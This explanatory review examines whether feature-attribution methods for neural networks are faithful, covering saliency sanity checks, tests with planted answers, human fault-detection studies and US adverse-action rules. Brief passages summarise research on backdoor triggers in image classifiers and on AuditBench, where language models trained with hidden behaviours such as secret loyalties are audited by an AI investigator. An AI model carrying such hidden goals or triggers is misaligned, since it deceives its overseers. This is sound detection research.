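An edge detector marks the outlines in a picture without using a trained model, so it can't reveal anything about one. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, found that its output looked strikingly like some of the heat maps then used to explain image classifiers. They proposed two tests that don't rely on visual inspection.

In the first test, the tester computes a heat map for a trained network, then replaces the network's weights with random values one layer at a time, starting from the top. The tester recomputes the map after each layer until nothing the network learned remains. In the second test, the tester trains a new network of the same design on images with shuffled labels. This network can memorise its training images but can't learn any real connection between a picture and its label. In both tests, the tester compares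 the new map with the original. If they are the same, the method can't help anyone find out what the trained network learned.

The gradient and Grad-CAM passed. Guided Backpropagation, which discards negative values as it propagates the gradient back through the network, failed, and so did its combination with Grad-CAM. Their maps barely changed even when every weight was random.

Whether Integrated Gradients passed the randomisation test depended on how the researchers compared the maps. After they randomised several blocks of the network, the outline of a bird was still visible, because the method multiplies by the input image. But the signs of the attributions changed, and the rank correlation that accounts for signs fell to zero almost immediately. An analyst who saw the bird could easily have mistaken the map for a genuine explanation.

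Later work broadly confirmed which methods respond to the weights. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that every method it tested that doesn't modify the gradient calculation responded to randomised weights. *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions* (2023) found that methods that remove features, such as SHAP, reliably pass the weight-randomisation test.

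Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that a method may fail a sanity check because of the task and not because of the method itself. If a picture contains a single handwritten digit on a blank background, the correct map for a trained network highlights the digit, and a random network's map may do so too. They therefore put two objects in each picture, such as an espresso and a baboon, and trained a network to name the one from a particular group of classes. Guided Backpropagation highlighted only the espresso for the trained network and both objects for the untrained ones, so it now passed the check.

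Yona and Greenfeld's evidence consists largely of example maps, though they knew which object was correct because they had designed the task. It shows that Guided Backpropagation's map sometimes depends on the model. But on ordinary photographs, where the map hardly changes, a user can't tell from it whether the network has learned anything. Yona and Greenfeld also conclude that the check may be too weak to separate good methods from bad ones, since both methods they tried passed on the new tasks.

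### Dead salmon and null networks

In 2009, neuroscientists scanned a dead salmon's brain with MRI while showing it photographs of people in social situations. Their standard analysis found activity that seemed to respond to the emotions in the pictures, because it made very many comparisons without correcting for chance. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that research on explaining neural networks has a similar problem.

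Its demonstration uses BERT, a language model, with entirely random weights. The researchers fed it 300 film reviews, averaged the internal activity over each review and looked for correlations with whether the review was positive. Many components of the activity passed the usual threshold for statistical significance. A probe, a small classifier trained on the internal activity, also predicted the sentiment with some success. The researchers deliberately left out the statistical correction that would have removed the correlations, so these false findings would have been easy to catch.

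The paper distinguishes four ways in which an explanation can fail, each of which has a counterpart in attributions:

| Failure | What goes wrong | Example with an attribution |
|---|---|---|
| Estimation error | The result varies with the random seed or the sample | SHAP samples too few subsets, and income ranks first on one run and third on the next |
| Misspecification | Even the best explanation of the permitted kind fits badly | The best straight line for Model B is still off by 0.75 in places |
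| Non-identifiability | Incompatible explanations fit equally well | Either of two features is enough, and naming just one of them fits as well as naming just the other |
| Mismatch between quantity and claim | The method measures something other than what the user concludes | A user reads a SHAP value as the effect of a small raise in income |

To guard against false findings, the paper proposes comparing the trained network with null networks, which have the same design but lack the mechanism that the researcher claims to have found. They may have fully random weights, one randomised block or only partial training. The researcher runs the whole analysis on $B$ null networks, gives each result a score $T$ for how well the explanation fits, and computes

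$$p = \frac{1 + \text{number of null networks with } T \geq T_{\text{trained}}}{B + 1}.$$

With 100 null networks, the smallest possible $p$ is 1/101, or about 0.01. A small $p$ means that networks without the mechanism rarely fit this well.

Comparing with randomised copies of the model is much stricter than comparing with random guessing. Sentiment probes on the trained BERT beat guessing by a wide margin at every layer, but no layer was statistically distinguishable from 100 randomised copies. For parts of speech, only the middle layers were distinguishable. The information was partly in the words themselves, and it survived passing through random layers.

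Attention maps, which show how strongly a language model's internal units connect one word to another, can mislead in the same way. In *LLMs Explain't*, Abdelhalim, Edinger and colleagues (2026) shuffled the internal representations of the words and found that the maps still seemed to show linguistic structure.

*The Dead Salmons* calls correcting such artefacts "a low bar" and considers non-identifiability the deeper problem. Comparison with null networks doesn't remove that problem, because two incompatible explanations can both fit the trained network far better than they fit any random network. The fourth failure can also survive the comparison, since a SHAP value may differ clearly from the values on null networks and still not be the effect of a small raise.

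For attributions, the paper suggests scoring each result by how well it matches the effects of real interventions on the network. The score depends on the choice of intervention, which determined whether SHAP or the gradient scored better on Model B.

### Failures that leave no trace

Passing a randomisation test is no evidence that a method's attributions are right. If we multiply all the attributions of a passing method by −1, the new method gives every applicant the opposite advice. But it also passes, because reversing both rankings leaves the rank correlation between the trained and scrambled networks' attributions unchanged.

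Comparing attributions with one another can reveal two kinds of failure without ground truth. First, if a lender runs SHAP twice on the same applicant and model, with the same settings, and gets a different top reason each time, at least one run is wrong. Sarpong and Commey count this as instability in the method itself, but they don't count a conflict between SHAP and Integrated Gradients that way. Second, an attribution map has failed if it stays the same when the tester scrambles the model's weights on a task where the correct map should change.

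None of these comparisons exposes an attribution that is stable, depends on the model and is wrong. Model B has a single feature, so SHAP needs no sampling and gives the same attribution of 1 on every run. Replacing the model's weights with random ones would almost certainly change that number, because it would change the model's outputs at 0 and 1. If $x$ is income, a positive attribution also looks sensible, since most people expect a higher income to help. But an applicant who acts on it by raising $x$ a little gets a lower score.

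## What do tests with planted answers show about deployed models?

We can call Model B's attribution misleading only because we know the curve behind it. Researchers can create neural networks with similarly known answers by altering the training data so that only certain features predict the label, setting the weights by hand, or cutting connections so that some inputs can't affect an output. They can then check whether an attribution is right. A lender has no known answer for its own model, so a method's success in these tests helps the lender only if it carries over to that model.

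### Planting a signal in the data

For *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (2021), Zhou, Booth and colleagues collected photographs of easily confused bird species and gave each one of two labels at random, so nothing in the original pictures could predict the label. They then altered part of every picture that had one of the two labels, for instance by adding a watermark or blurring a patch, and left the other pictures alone. A network that ignores the alteration would be right only half the time on average, so a network with 95% accuracy must be using it.

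They trained 100 networks, each on one pair of species and one of five alterations, and examined the 70% that exceeded 95% accuracy. For each attribution, they measured the share of its total absolute value that fell inside the region where the alteration could appear. They used the same region for unaltered pictures, because a network can also learn that a missing watermark indicates the other label.

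A correct attribution should fall almost entirely inside that region, but none of the five methods did so consistently. SHAP did best, with an average of 69% inside the region. A random heat map would have scored about 40%, the region's average share of the picture. The methods often located a watermark better than its absence, so they could easily mislead a user who asked why the network chose the unwatermarked class. SHAP also did better on larger watermarks, although users most need help with artefacts that are hard to see.

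The 100% target is a little strict for some alterations. A network may recognise a brightened patch by comparing it with the surrounding pixels, in which case those pixels matter too. This is less of a problem for a watermark, which a network can recognise without the surrounding pixels.

In a second experiment, Zhou and colleagues gave random labels to 12,000 beer reviews. They replaced every article with "the" in reviews with one label and with "a" in reviews with the other. The network classified over 97% of the test reviews correctly, so it must have used the articles. People often treat a network's attention weights as attributions. These weights set how much each word contributes to the network's summary of a text. The articles received 8.6% of the attention, only slightly more than their 7.9% share of the words.

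Rationale models, which select some of the words and predict from those alone, did much better, finding the articles almost perfectly in all but one setting. But when Zhou and colleagues made the articles informative in only one half of each review, these models missed some informative articles and selected useless ones from the other half.

### Why high accuracy is not enough

A network's accuracy can show that it uses a planted signal, but not which part of the signal. *AttributionLab* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a network that identifies squares, which could be perfectly accurate whether it relies on the whole square, on straight lines or on corners. If it relies on corners, a heat map that marks only the corners is correct, but a test that expects the whole square would penalise that heat map.

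They also trained a network that ignored part of what they had planted. Their dataset had only two images, one for each class. The first showed a rectangle in the centre and a smaller one near the edge, and the second showed two circles in a similar arrangement. The trained network classified both images correctly, even when it saw only the objects near the edge. When it saw only the central objects, its accuracy fell to 50%, the same as guessing. Two images can't establish how often this happens, but they show that a network can reach perfect accuracy without using everything its designers intended.

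Zhou and colleagues largely avoid this problem because their random labels remove other routes to high accuracy, and their score requires only that the attribution fall somewhere inside the altered region. As a result, the score can't grade the details of a heat map within that region. They also found a fault in a 2020 test by Adebayo and colleagues, which paired dogs and birds with different backgrounds and treated the background as the correct answer. A network trained on those pictures could classify them from either the animal or the background alone.

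Some recent work still uses a model's accuracy to infer which features it relies on. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* describes a dataset of circles, squares and triangles on busy backgrounds from the *Where's Waldo?* books, and counts the whole shape as the correct answer because the networks are about 99% accurate. That accuracy is good evidence that the networks use the shape and not the background, but they may use only part of the shape, since a single corner is enough to rule out a circle.

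### Setting the weights by hand

Zhang and colleagues remove the doubt by choosing the weights themselves. Their main network has 17 layers and names the most common colour among patches on a dark grey background. The early layers output 1 for each pixel that exactly matches a listed colour, and the later layers add up the matches. Every pixel in a patch therefore matters equally, counting towards the answer if it is the named colour and against it if it is another colour.

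Each heat map was scored on how much of its attribution fell on relevant pixels and how many of the relevant pixels it covered, with a pass mark of 0.5 out of 1. DeepSHAP is a fast approximation of SHAP for neural networks, and occlusion hides patches of the image and measures the change in output.

| Method | Passed | Failed |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSHAP | Finding relevant pixels, ignoring signs | Separating pixels that count for the answer from those that count against it |
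| LIME | With a recent algorithm for dividing the image into regions | With an older algorithm |
| Integrated Gradients and occlusion | With the true background colour as the baseline | With black as the baseline |
| Grad-CAM | Finding pixels that count for the answer | Not designed to show pixels that count against it |

The true background had a value of 20 out of 255 in each colour channel, which most people would struggle to tell from black. Integrated Gradients failed because of that small difference. In an ordinary photograph, no single colour represents the absence of an object, so a user can't look up the correct baseline.

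The same network can also test the perturbation scores that researchers use when they lack ground truth. Zhang and colleagues added channels that react unpredictably to unfamiliar colours, as trained networks often do. The rank correlation between the methods' insertion ranking and their true ranking fell from 0.42 to 0.02, and the correlation for deletion fell from 0.61 to 0.47.

*XAI-Units* (Lee, Wong and colleagues, 2025) is a larger collection of hand-built networks, each with matching data and a single behaviour to test, such as one feature cancelling another. Because the researchers know how each network works, they can blame a bad score on the attribution method or its software. Their tests exposed a discrepancy in a popular attribution library. The networks are not meant to imitate real-world models.

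### Cutting the connections

Rao, Böhle and Schiele (*Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods*, 2022) obtained a partial ground truth from networks trained on ordinary photographs. They arranged four photographs in a two-by-two grid, passed each one separately through the network's image-processing layers and gave each its own final classifier. The output for the top-left photograph then can't depend on the other three, so any attribution to them is wrong. They put a photograph of the same class in the bottom-right corner to catch methods that highlight anything resembling that class.

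The test used 2,000 attributions per method. The gradient-based methods, including Integrated Gradients, were almost perfect, but they could hardly fail, because the gradient for a disconnected pixel is always zero. Grad-CAM marked both photographs of the same class because it averages gradients over the whole grid, which discards their locations.

A perfect score on this test is weak evidence, since a method could earn it by placing random numbers only within the top-left photograph. Rao and colleagues acknowledge that they can't judge attributions within the correct photograph. Grad-CAM is certainly wrong here, but its error may matter less on an ordinary network. If a picture contains two dogs and the network pools evidence from the whole picture, both dogs can affect the output and a heat map should mark both.

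Khakzar, Khorsandi and colleagues, in *Do Explanations Explain?* (also 2022), leave a trained network unchanged and construct the input instead. They start from random noise and optimise one patch to produce a chosen output and another to have almost no effect on that output. A correct method should give the second patch no credit. Over 1,000 such images, the average score for wrongly given credit (0 is best) was 0.14 for Grad-CAM, 0.53 for Integrated Gradients and 1.03 for DeepSHAP. Integrated Gradients did better than Grad-CAM on the grids but worse here, partly because an ineffective patch is still connected to the network and can have nonzero gradients.

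### Results from 2026

In 2026, Miró-Nicolau and colleagues tested nine current attribution methods on images, time series and tabular data. The images are computer-generated birds whose species depends on the combination of beak, wings, tail and other parts. Because the training images include birds with missing parts, the researchers can remove the wings to measure how much they matter without giving the network an unfamiliar kind of image. They made the time series by turning the birds into black silhouettes and tracing the outlines. The tabular data has three features with 100 levels each, and they measured a feature's importance by lowering it by one level.

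The scores below measure how closely an attribution matches the true distribution of importance, where 1 is a perfect match. RISE estimates importance by repeatedly hiding random parts of the input.

| Method | Silhouettes | Time series | Tabular data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.38 | not tested | 0.98 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.38 | not tested | 0.64 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.34 | 0.01 | 0.60 |
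| RISE | 0.34 | 0.52 | not tested |
| LIME | 0.29 | 0.44 | 0.56 |

No method did well on all the data it was tested on. Even on the silhouettes alone, the ranking depends on the measure. LIME has the lowest score in the table, but it scored 0.93 on a measure of how well a method separates relevant from irrelevant pixels, while the gradient scored 0.50, the same as chance.

The gradient's 0.98 on tabular data is less impressive than it looks, because the test lowered a feature by only one level out of 100, and the gradient measures the effect of very small changes. Integrated Gradients, with a baseline of zero, measures how much each feature contributes to the change in output between that baseline and the input, which is not what the researchers scored.

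The low scores on silhouettes are also hard to interpret. The framework gives every pixel in a part the same importance, but a network might recognise a wing by its outline, and a method that correctly marked the outline would lose points. KernelSHAP also had only 25 samples per image, so its result may reflect the settings as much as the method. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues conclude that different methods suit different kinds of data, and that synthetic tests should complement rather than replace evaluations in real applications.

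### From the test model to the deployed one

Zhang and colleagues call a method faithful for a class of models $\mathcal{F}$ if its score $M$ reaches a threshold $\gamma$ on every one of them:

$$M(f) \geq \gamma \quad \text{for all } f \in \mathcal{F}.$$

A single failure on a model with planted answers refutes the claim that an attribution method works on every model, while a pass leaves all other models untested. But a lender only needs the method to work on its own model, and a pass or a failure on a test model is probabilistic evidence of whether it will.

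Suppose a method has a 50% chance of working on the lender's model. If it works there, it passes a simple test 95% of the time. If it doesn't, it still passes 60% of the time, because the test is easier than the real task. Failing the test then lowers the probability that the method works from 50% to 11%, but passing raises it only to 61%. If the test resembled the lender's model so closely that an unsuitable method passed just 10% of the time, passing would raise that probability to about 90%. Nobody can measure these pass rates, because that would require knowing which methods work on deployed models.

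There is evidence that attribution methods do better on simple tests. Kim, Plumb and Talwalkar (2021), in *Sanity Simulations for Saliency Methods*, trained networks on small black images containing a letter and two boxes. They chose the rule by which these objects determined the label, and checked what each network had learned by changing one object at a time. A method succeeded if more than half of its attribution fell on the relevant objects. When the label depended on one object, most methods succeeded on average. When it depended on a combination of objects, only one method succeeded on every type of image, and only for one of the five rules. With photographs of baseball stadiums as backgrounds, every method fell far short of success in its worst cases, even for rules with one object.

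Integrated Gradients, one of the better methods, highlighted nearly every object no matter which rule the network followed, so a user who didn't already know the rule couldn't have worked it out from the heat maps. Kim and colleagues therefore treat scores on their images as a rough, optimistic upper limit on how well a method would do in more complicated settings.

A pass would be more informative if the lender knew that its model resembled the test model in the ways that matter, which can include minor design details. In the hand-built chemistry networks of Matuszek and colleagues, changing only the final step largely decided whether Integrated Gradients succeeded. Rao and colleagues found that smoothing the gradient multiplied by the input improved its heat maps on one network but not on another. Adding batch normalisation, a standard component, to the first network removed the improvement.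 *AGOP-IxG* tests methods on a single neural network design and warns that the results may differ for tree-based models, which are common for tabular data.

The other difficulty is circularity. Kim and colleagues' results suggest that a lender should ask whether its model relies on single features or on combinations of them. But the lender wanted an attribution to find out how the model reaches its decisions.

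Combining the results of many tests doesn't remove either difficulty. In *Exploring SAIG Methods for an Objective Evaluation of XAI*, Miró-Nicolau, Moyà-Alcover and Arias-Duart (2026) reviewed sixteen image tests with planted answers that together covered 32 explanation methods, and found no consensus about which methods are best. The choice of test therefore still matters.

Zhou and colleagues recommend a dry run, in which developers first train models that are certain to use a known feature and check that the attribution method finds it. The test model can be much more like the deployed one because the developer can keep the same kind of data, network design and settings. A lender could give old applications random labels, make one field predict them, and see whether SHAP ranks that field first. If it doesn't, the lender has a good reason not to use SHAP on the real model. But the test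 model has only one useful field to learn, while the real model may combine dozens, so a pass shows only that SHAP can handle the kind of simple rule that Kim and colleagues found easiest for attribution methods. The lender also knows which field to look for, unlike someone searching for an unknown fault.

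## Can people use attributions to find a fault they do not know about?

Suppose an engineer receives a network that grades arthritis from knee X-rays and does not know that the network relies on a hospital tag in some of the images. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) built an experiment around this situation in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. Most tests with planted answers measure whether a heat map covers a signal the tester already has in mind. This experiment also tested whether a heat map would alert someone who had no particular signal in mind.

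### Three planted signals

Adebayo and colleagues used X-rays of hands (from which the network estimates an age group), X-rays of knees, and photographs of ten dog breeds. They added a hospital tag, a pattern of vertical stripes or a blurred background to the training images of one class. Unlike the tag and the stripes, the blur is not easy to see.

To confirm that a network relied on the tag, they pasted it onto untagged images that the network had put in other classes. The spurious score is the share of these images that the network then moved to the tag's class. They counted a network as faulty if its score was above 0.85, and as clean if its score was below 0.1 for every class and every signal.

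They then made heat maps with the gradient, SmoothGrad, Integrated Gradients and Guided Backpropagation, and compared them using a measure of visual similarity. Identical images score 1. Adebayo and colleagues treat 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and anything above 0.75 as high. For the tag, the four methods scored in these ranges:

| Question | Heat maps compared | Hands | Knees | Dogs |
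|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does the map show a known tag? (high is good) | Faulty network on a tagged image, and a mask of the tag | 0.65–0.81 | 0.47–0.76 | 0.71–0.88 |
| Does a faulty network look clean when the tag is absent? (low is good) | Faulty and clean networks on an untagged image | 0.35–0.75 | 0.32–0.66 | 0.39–0.64 |
| Does a clean network look faulty? (low is good) | Clean and faulty networks on a tagged image | 0.51–0.68 | 0.45–0.69 | 0.59–0.73 |
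| Does the map show a tag that the network ignores? (low is good) | Clean network on a tagged image, and a mask of the tag | 0.46–0.61 | 0.41–0.63 | 0.73–0.81 |

An engineer who suspects the tag can therefore get a heat map that highlights it. The maps highlighted the blur much less accurately, scoring between 0.13 and 0.35 against the correct region, so knowing about the blur in advance would not have helped much.

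The maps also highlighted the tag in networks that ignored it. On the dog photographs, the gradient's maps matched the tag slightly better for clean networks (0.76) than for faulty ones (0.71). Guided Backpropagation was the best at showing a known tag, but it also gave the strongest false alarms on all three datasets. A bright patch over the tag is weak evidence of a fault if a clean network would produce nearly the same patch.

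The results on untagged images are harder to interpret. For every method except Guided Backpropagation, the maps from the faulty and clean networks were only weakly similar, with scores of 0.32 to 0.42. The fault may not be the reason they differed, because two clean networks with different random seeds may also give different maps, and the measure does not correct for that. The engineer also has no clean network to compare theirs with.

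Even a perfectly accurate attribution map can't highlight a feature that isn't in the image. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) describes a network that learned a shortcut from a patch planted in its training images. Grad-CAM could not reveal the patch on a misclassified test image that didn't contain it. The paper instead traces the prediction back to regions of the training images.

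### What 200 people concluded

Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for deployment, on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). They randomly assigned participants to two groups and told only one about possible spurious signals. About half of the participants had trained a machine-learning model before.

Some participants saw SmoothGrad heat maps, and others saw results from TCAV, which measures how strongly a network's output for a class responds to a concept that the user defines with example images. A third group saw the training images that had most influenced a prediction, and a control group saw only the predictions. The table gives the median ratings.

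| Explanation | Clean model, not told | Faulty model, not told | Clean model, told | Faulty model, told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

No explanation led the uninformed participants to reject the faulty model conclusively; their median rating was 3, the middle of the scale. Among the informed participants, only those with TCAV had a median below 3.

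Adebayo and colleagues conclude that none of the methods was effective for uninformed participants, which is a little stronger than these numbers support. Uninformed participants who saw SmoothGrad or TCAV explanations rated the faulty model one point below the clean one, while those who saw only predictions gave both a 4. The explanations may have made people slightly more cautious, but their rating still amounted to a "maybe" for a classifier that should not be used. The task also involved dog breeds, and radiologists looking at X-rays might do better or worse.

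TCAV's advantage depends on the user thinking of the right concept. TCAV detected the network's reliance on the tag or the stripes when the researchers tested for those concepts. When they tested only ordinary concepts, such as the bones a radiologist examines, the scores for faulty and clean networks were indistinguishable.

### A classifier that reads heat maps

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, criticise these similarity measures. They created ideal heat maps, which highlighted a planted stripe whenever the network relied on it, and compared them with maps of pure noise. On the known-signal measure, the ideal maps scored 1.000 and the noise 0.965. On the measure for untagged images, the ideal maps scored 0.991 and the noise 0.996. An analyst could hardly tell from these scores which maps contained information.

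The criticism makes the similarity scores less reliable as absolute measures. However, Adebayo and colleagues found that two random images normally score below 0.005, so the noise result may depend on how each team scaled its images. The criticism does not affect the user study.

Cardozo and colleagues propose replacing the human reader with a trained classifier. For each planted artefact, they trained 100 faulty networks and 100 clean ones on simple computer-generated shapes. They used heat maps from 70 networks of each kind to train a classifier that labels a map as coming from a faulty or a clean network. They then tested it on maps from the other 60 networks. Its accuracy is the Explainer Divergence Score, and guessing would give 50%. These are the results for Integrated Gradients on two datasets, where "unaffected images" contain no artefact and belong to classes that the artefact never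 marked:

| Planted artefact | dSprites, all images | dSprites, unaffected images | 3dshapes, all images | 3dshapes, unaffected images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square | 80% | 59% | 100% | 100% |
| Stripe | 83% | 69% | 99.6% | 99.7% |
| Noise | 72% | 61% | 98.7% | 98.4% |

Heat maps can contain information about a fault even when the artefact is absent from the image. Cardozo and colleagues saw no obvious sign in the unaffected 3dshapes maps that a person could have used, yet the classifier was almost always right. It is therefore too strong to say that attributions reveal nothing about unsuspected faults.

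This doesn't help the engineer with the knee network, though. The classifier learned from 140 networks that the researchers had labelled faulty or clean, and the faulty ones all had the same planted artefact. An engineer who could label networks this way would already know what was wrong with them. The engineer could plant squares and stripes in test networks and train a classifier on those, but the experiment does not test whether that classifier would detect a kind of fault that was not in its training data.

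Denain and Steinhardt (2022), in *Auditing Visualizations*, manage without labelled faulty models. They trained 12 normal networks that differed only in their random seeds, and measured how far a suspect network's heat map was from theirs:

$$A = \frac{\text{average distance from the suspect map to the 12 normal maps}}{\text{average distance between the normal maps}}.$$

The denominator corrects for ordinary variation between networks, which Adebayo and colleagues' measure does not do. A method counted as detecting a suspect network if that network's average score over 50 test photographs was higher than every normal network's.

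The attribution methods detected nearly all of the networks whose accuracy had clearly dropped, but did much worse when accuracy was almost normal. Integrated Gradients detected all four networks trained on photographs with the class number printed in a corner, but only one of six with a backdoor, a planted pixel pattern that causes wrong answers. Grad-CAM detected one of the four trained on numbered photographs and three of the six with a backdoor. No method detected the networks trained without one of the classes, or the one trained on photographs with blurred faces.

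Comparing a network with normal ones is more realistic than training on labelled faults, but the engineer needs networks without the fault. If the hospital trained 12 reference networks on its own X-rays, they would probably all learn to use the tag, and the faulty network would look normal. Reference networks trained on another hospital's images might avoid the tag, but their maps could differ from the faulty network's for many harmless reasons.

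### Searching for planted triggers

In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) planted 12 triggers in an image classifier and tested whether tools could help people discover them. One trigger, a smiley emoji, made the classifier output "bullfrog" 96% of the time. The researchers point out that an attribution can't reveal a trigger unless the user already has an image containing it. They put each of the patch triggers into about one in 3,000 training images. If a patch trigger were equally rare among the images an auditor inspects, there would be a 97% chance that none of 100 randomly chosen heat maps came from an image containing it.

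They then tested 16 attribution methods on images that contained a trigger, an advantage that someone looking for an unknown fault may not have, and measured how well each map matched the trigger's location. Only occlusion consistently did better than an edge detector, which adds little to what a person can see in the image. Five others, including LIME and the gradient, beat the edge detector modestly on average.

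For users without such images, Casper and colleagues tested nine tools that generate pictures designed to trigger a given output. They showed the pictures to 1,000 people, who had to pick the true trigger from eight options. Guessing would be right 12.5% of the time, and no single tool got people above 50%. An engineer looking for an unknown fault would not have a list of options to help. Casper and colleagues warn that networks learn planted triggers unusually strongly, so real faults may be harder to find.

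### Repeats in 2026

The newest evidence on false alarms comes from *Feature salience* (Clark, Oliveira and colleagues, 2026). They trained networks to tell cats from dogs under three conditions. In the first, a translucent watermark appeared on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats. In the second, it appeared on half of each, so it was uninformative. In the third, there were no watermarks. The first set of networks learned to rely on the watermark. Their chance of ranking a random dog picture above a random cat picture fell from 92% to 79% when the watermark was no longer informative.

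Five attribution methods gave the watermarked area about twice the average importance, whether the networks had been trained with informative watermarks, useless watermarks or none. The presence of a watermark in the test image explained 45% to 67% of the variation in that importance. Whether the watermark had been informative or useless in training explained at most 3%. The importance was highest for networks trained without watermarks.

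Clark and colleagues conclude that the maps mainly reflect how much a feature stands out in the picture. They tested this by reversing the colour encoding, so that dark pixels had high values. The networks were about as accurate as before, but three of the five methods now tended to give the watermarked area less importance when the watermark was present than when it was absent. Two of them did so in all three conditions, and the third, Integrated Gradients, did so in all but the networks trained without watermarks.

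Some of this attribution may still be accurate, because an unfamiliar watermark can change a network's output on a given image. The map would then mislead only a user who concluded that the network had learned to associate watermarks with dogs. But people looking for shortcuts use maps to draw this kind of conclusion. The study used convolutional networks, so it does not show how often this happens with newer image models.

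For language models, the closest repeats have tested tools that read a network's internal activity, not attributions to its input. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) trained 56 models with hidden behaviours, such as secret political loyalties, and had an AI investigator look for them without knowing what they were. The investigator could make ten guesses, and it succeeded in 35.5% of runs when it could only chat with the model and in 58.0% with its best tool, which used another model to write many varied prompts. Sparse autoencoders, which split internal activity into features that researchers often read as concepts, helped little.

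Planted behaviours may be easier to find than natural ones, so *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) collected unexpected behaviours that nobody had planted and tested whether changing the prompt removed them. One model misdescribed a function's range because of its parameter names, and the error almost vanished when the researchers renamed them. An AI predictor then judged whether a given edit would change the behaviour. Three tools for reading the model's internal activity gave the predictor no advantage over reading the conversation alone.

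The tools' outputs usually mentioned both the cause and the behaviour, but one tool's descriptions explicitly connected the two for only 0.6% of the edits that mattered. Similarly, when a heat map marks a watermark, the user still has to find out what the watermark does.

### Confirming a suspicion and forming one

Attributions can help confirm a fault that someone already suspects, if the fault is visible. Adebayo and colleagues advise computing them on images that contain the suspected signal, and for the class that the signal is supposed to indicate. Because of the false alarms, an engineer should also look at the map for a network known to ignore the signal. More simply, an engineer who suspects the tag can paste it onto other X-rays and count how many answers change, as the researchers did to compute the spurious score.

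In some studies that seem to show discovery, participants or researchers already knew what kind of fault to look for. Kaufman, Endres and colleagues (2025), in *Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?*, showed 818 non-experts displays from SHAP, LIME and similar tools for loan models. Clearer displays made people more likely to notice bias, but the questionnaire asked whether the model included potentially discriminating factors. *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification* (2025) combines heat maps from many images. A planted watermark began to stand out once about 15% of the training set was watermarked, but the researchers had put the watermark on every test image they explained. According to *Mask of Truth*, methods for detecting bias in medical imaging also often rely on prior knowledge of the bias.

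*Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) argues that audits using explanations have repeatedly uncovered non-obvious faults in accurate models. The best-known case is a classifier that recognised horses by a photographer's watermark. *Ensuring Medical AI Safety* (2025) credits this discovery to a technique that groups similar heat maps and looks for unusual groups.

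Clark and colleagues used the original horse study's attribution method with the same settings, and it highlighted watermarks whether or not the network had learned to rely on them. The heat maps usefully drew attention to the horse watermark, but researchers established the fault by noticing that the watermark appeared mostly on pictures of one class. The published discoveries also don't include a count of the audits that missed a fault, so they show that discovery is possible but not how often it happens.

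Automated searches might eventually help people find faults they don't already suspect. *"World Knowledge" in the Weights* (2026) searches a vision transformer's circuits for concepts that strongly influence a class but rarely occur with it. It found graffiti for "freight car" and bird feeders for "hummingbird", both of which earlier work had already reported as faults. That agreement is a good check on the search, but finding a fault that nobody has reported would be a harder test. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) also finds the graffiti, but it starts from an image that contains the spurious feature.

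Unknown faults may be easier to find in tabular data, because its features have names. *Should AI models be explainable to clinicians?* describes a model that predicted deaths in intensive care from a large number of variables. On closer inspection, a priest's visit turned out to be a strong predictor of imminent death. Anyone who saw that variable near the top of a list could recognise the problem without having suspected it. But an ordinary name can hide a fault. In a lender's model, a large attribution for postcode looks reasonable to an analyst who doesn't know that postcode closely tracks race among the applicants.

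## What happens when unchecked attributions are used in credit, medicine and regulation?

An analyst who accepts a large attribution for postcode as reasonable can still run more tests on the model. Rejected applicants, trial designers and regulators usually receive only the conclusion someone else drew from an attribution, and they have no model to test. The harm from a failed attribution therefore depends on who relies on it and for what.

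### The reasons a US lender must give

US lenders that refuse credit must state their principal reasons or tell applicants they can request them. Congress added this requirement to the Equal Credit Opportunity Act in 1976, expecting it to reduce discrimination and help applicants improve their credit records or correct mistakes in them. A lender whose model combines hundreds of variables may need an attribution to find the reasons. The applicant will then assume that the top-ranked features prevented them from getting the loan.

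Regulation B implements the Act, and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) publishes the official interpretation. The CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9* covers several questions that arise when a lender turns a score into reasons:

| Question | Official interpretation |
|---|---|
| Which factors may the lender list? | Only factors that the scoring system actually scored |
| May the lender leave out a principal reason? | No |
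| How many reasons must it give? | No fixed number, but more than four are unlikely to help |
| Must it explain how a factor hurt the applicant? | No, "length of residence" is enough |
| How must it select the reasons? | No single method is compulsory |

The reasons must also "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". The CFPB gives two examples of acceptable ways to choose them. A lender can pick the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below the average, either of all applicants or of those whose total score was at or slightly above the pass mark. Any method with results substantially similar to either is also acceptable.

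These duties still apply in 2026, although the CFPB has withdrawn its advice on how they apply to AI. The CFPB's 2022 circular, *Adverse action notification requirements in connection with credit decisions*, warned that post-hoc explanations only approximate a model and that lenders had to be able to validate them, "which may not be possible with less interpretable models". The CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* lists that circular among the documents withdrawn on May 12, 2025.

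The CFPB then amended Regulation B in April 2026. According to the CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002*, the new rule removes the "effects test", under which a neutral policy could be unlawful because it hurt one group more than another. The rule took effect on July 21, 2026, according to the law firm Husch Blackwell. Shanklin and colleagues point out that the amendment left in place the duty to give reasons and the ban on treating people differently because of a protected characteristic. Accurate reasons arguably matter more after this change, because a discrimination claim now depends more on what the lender's model used.

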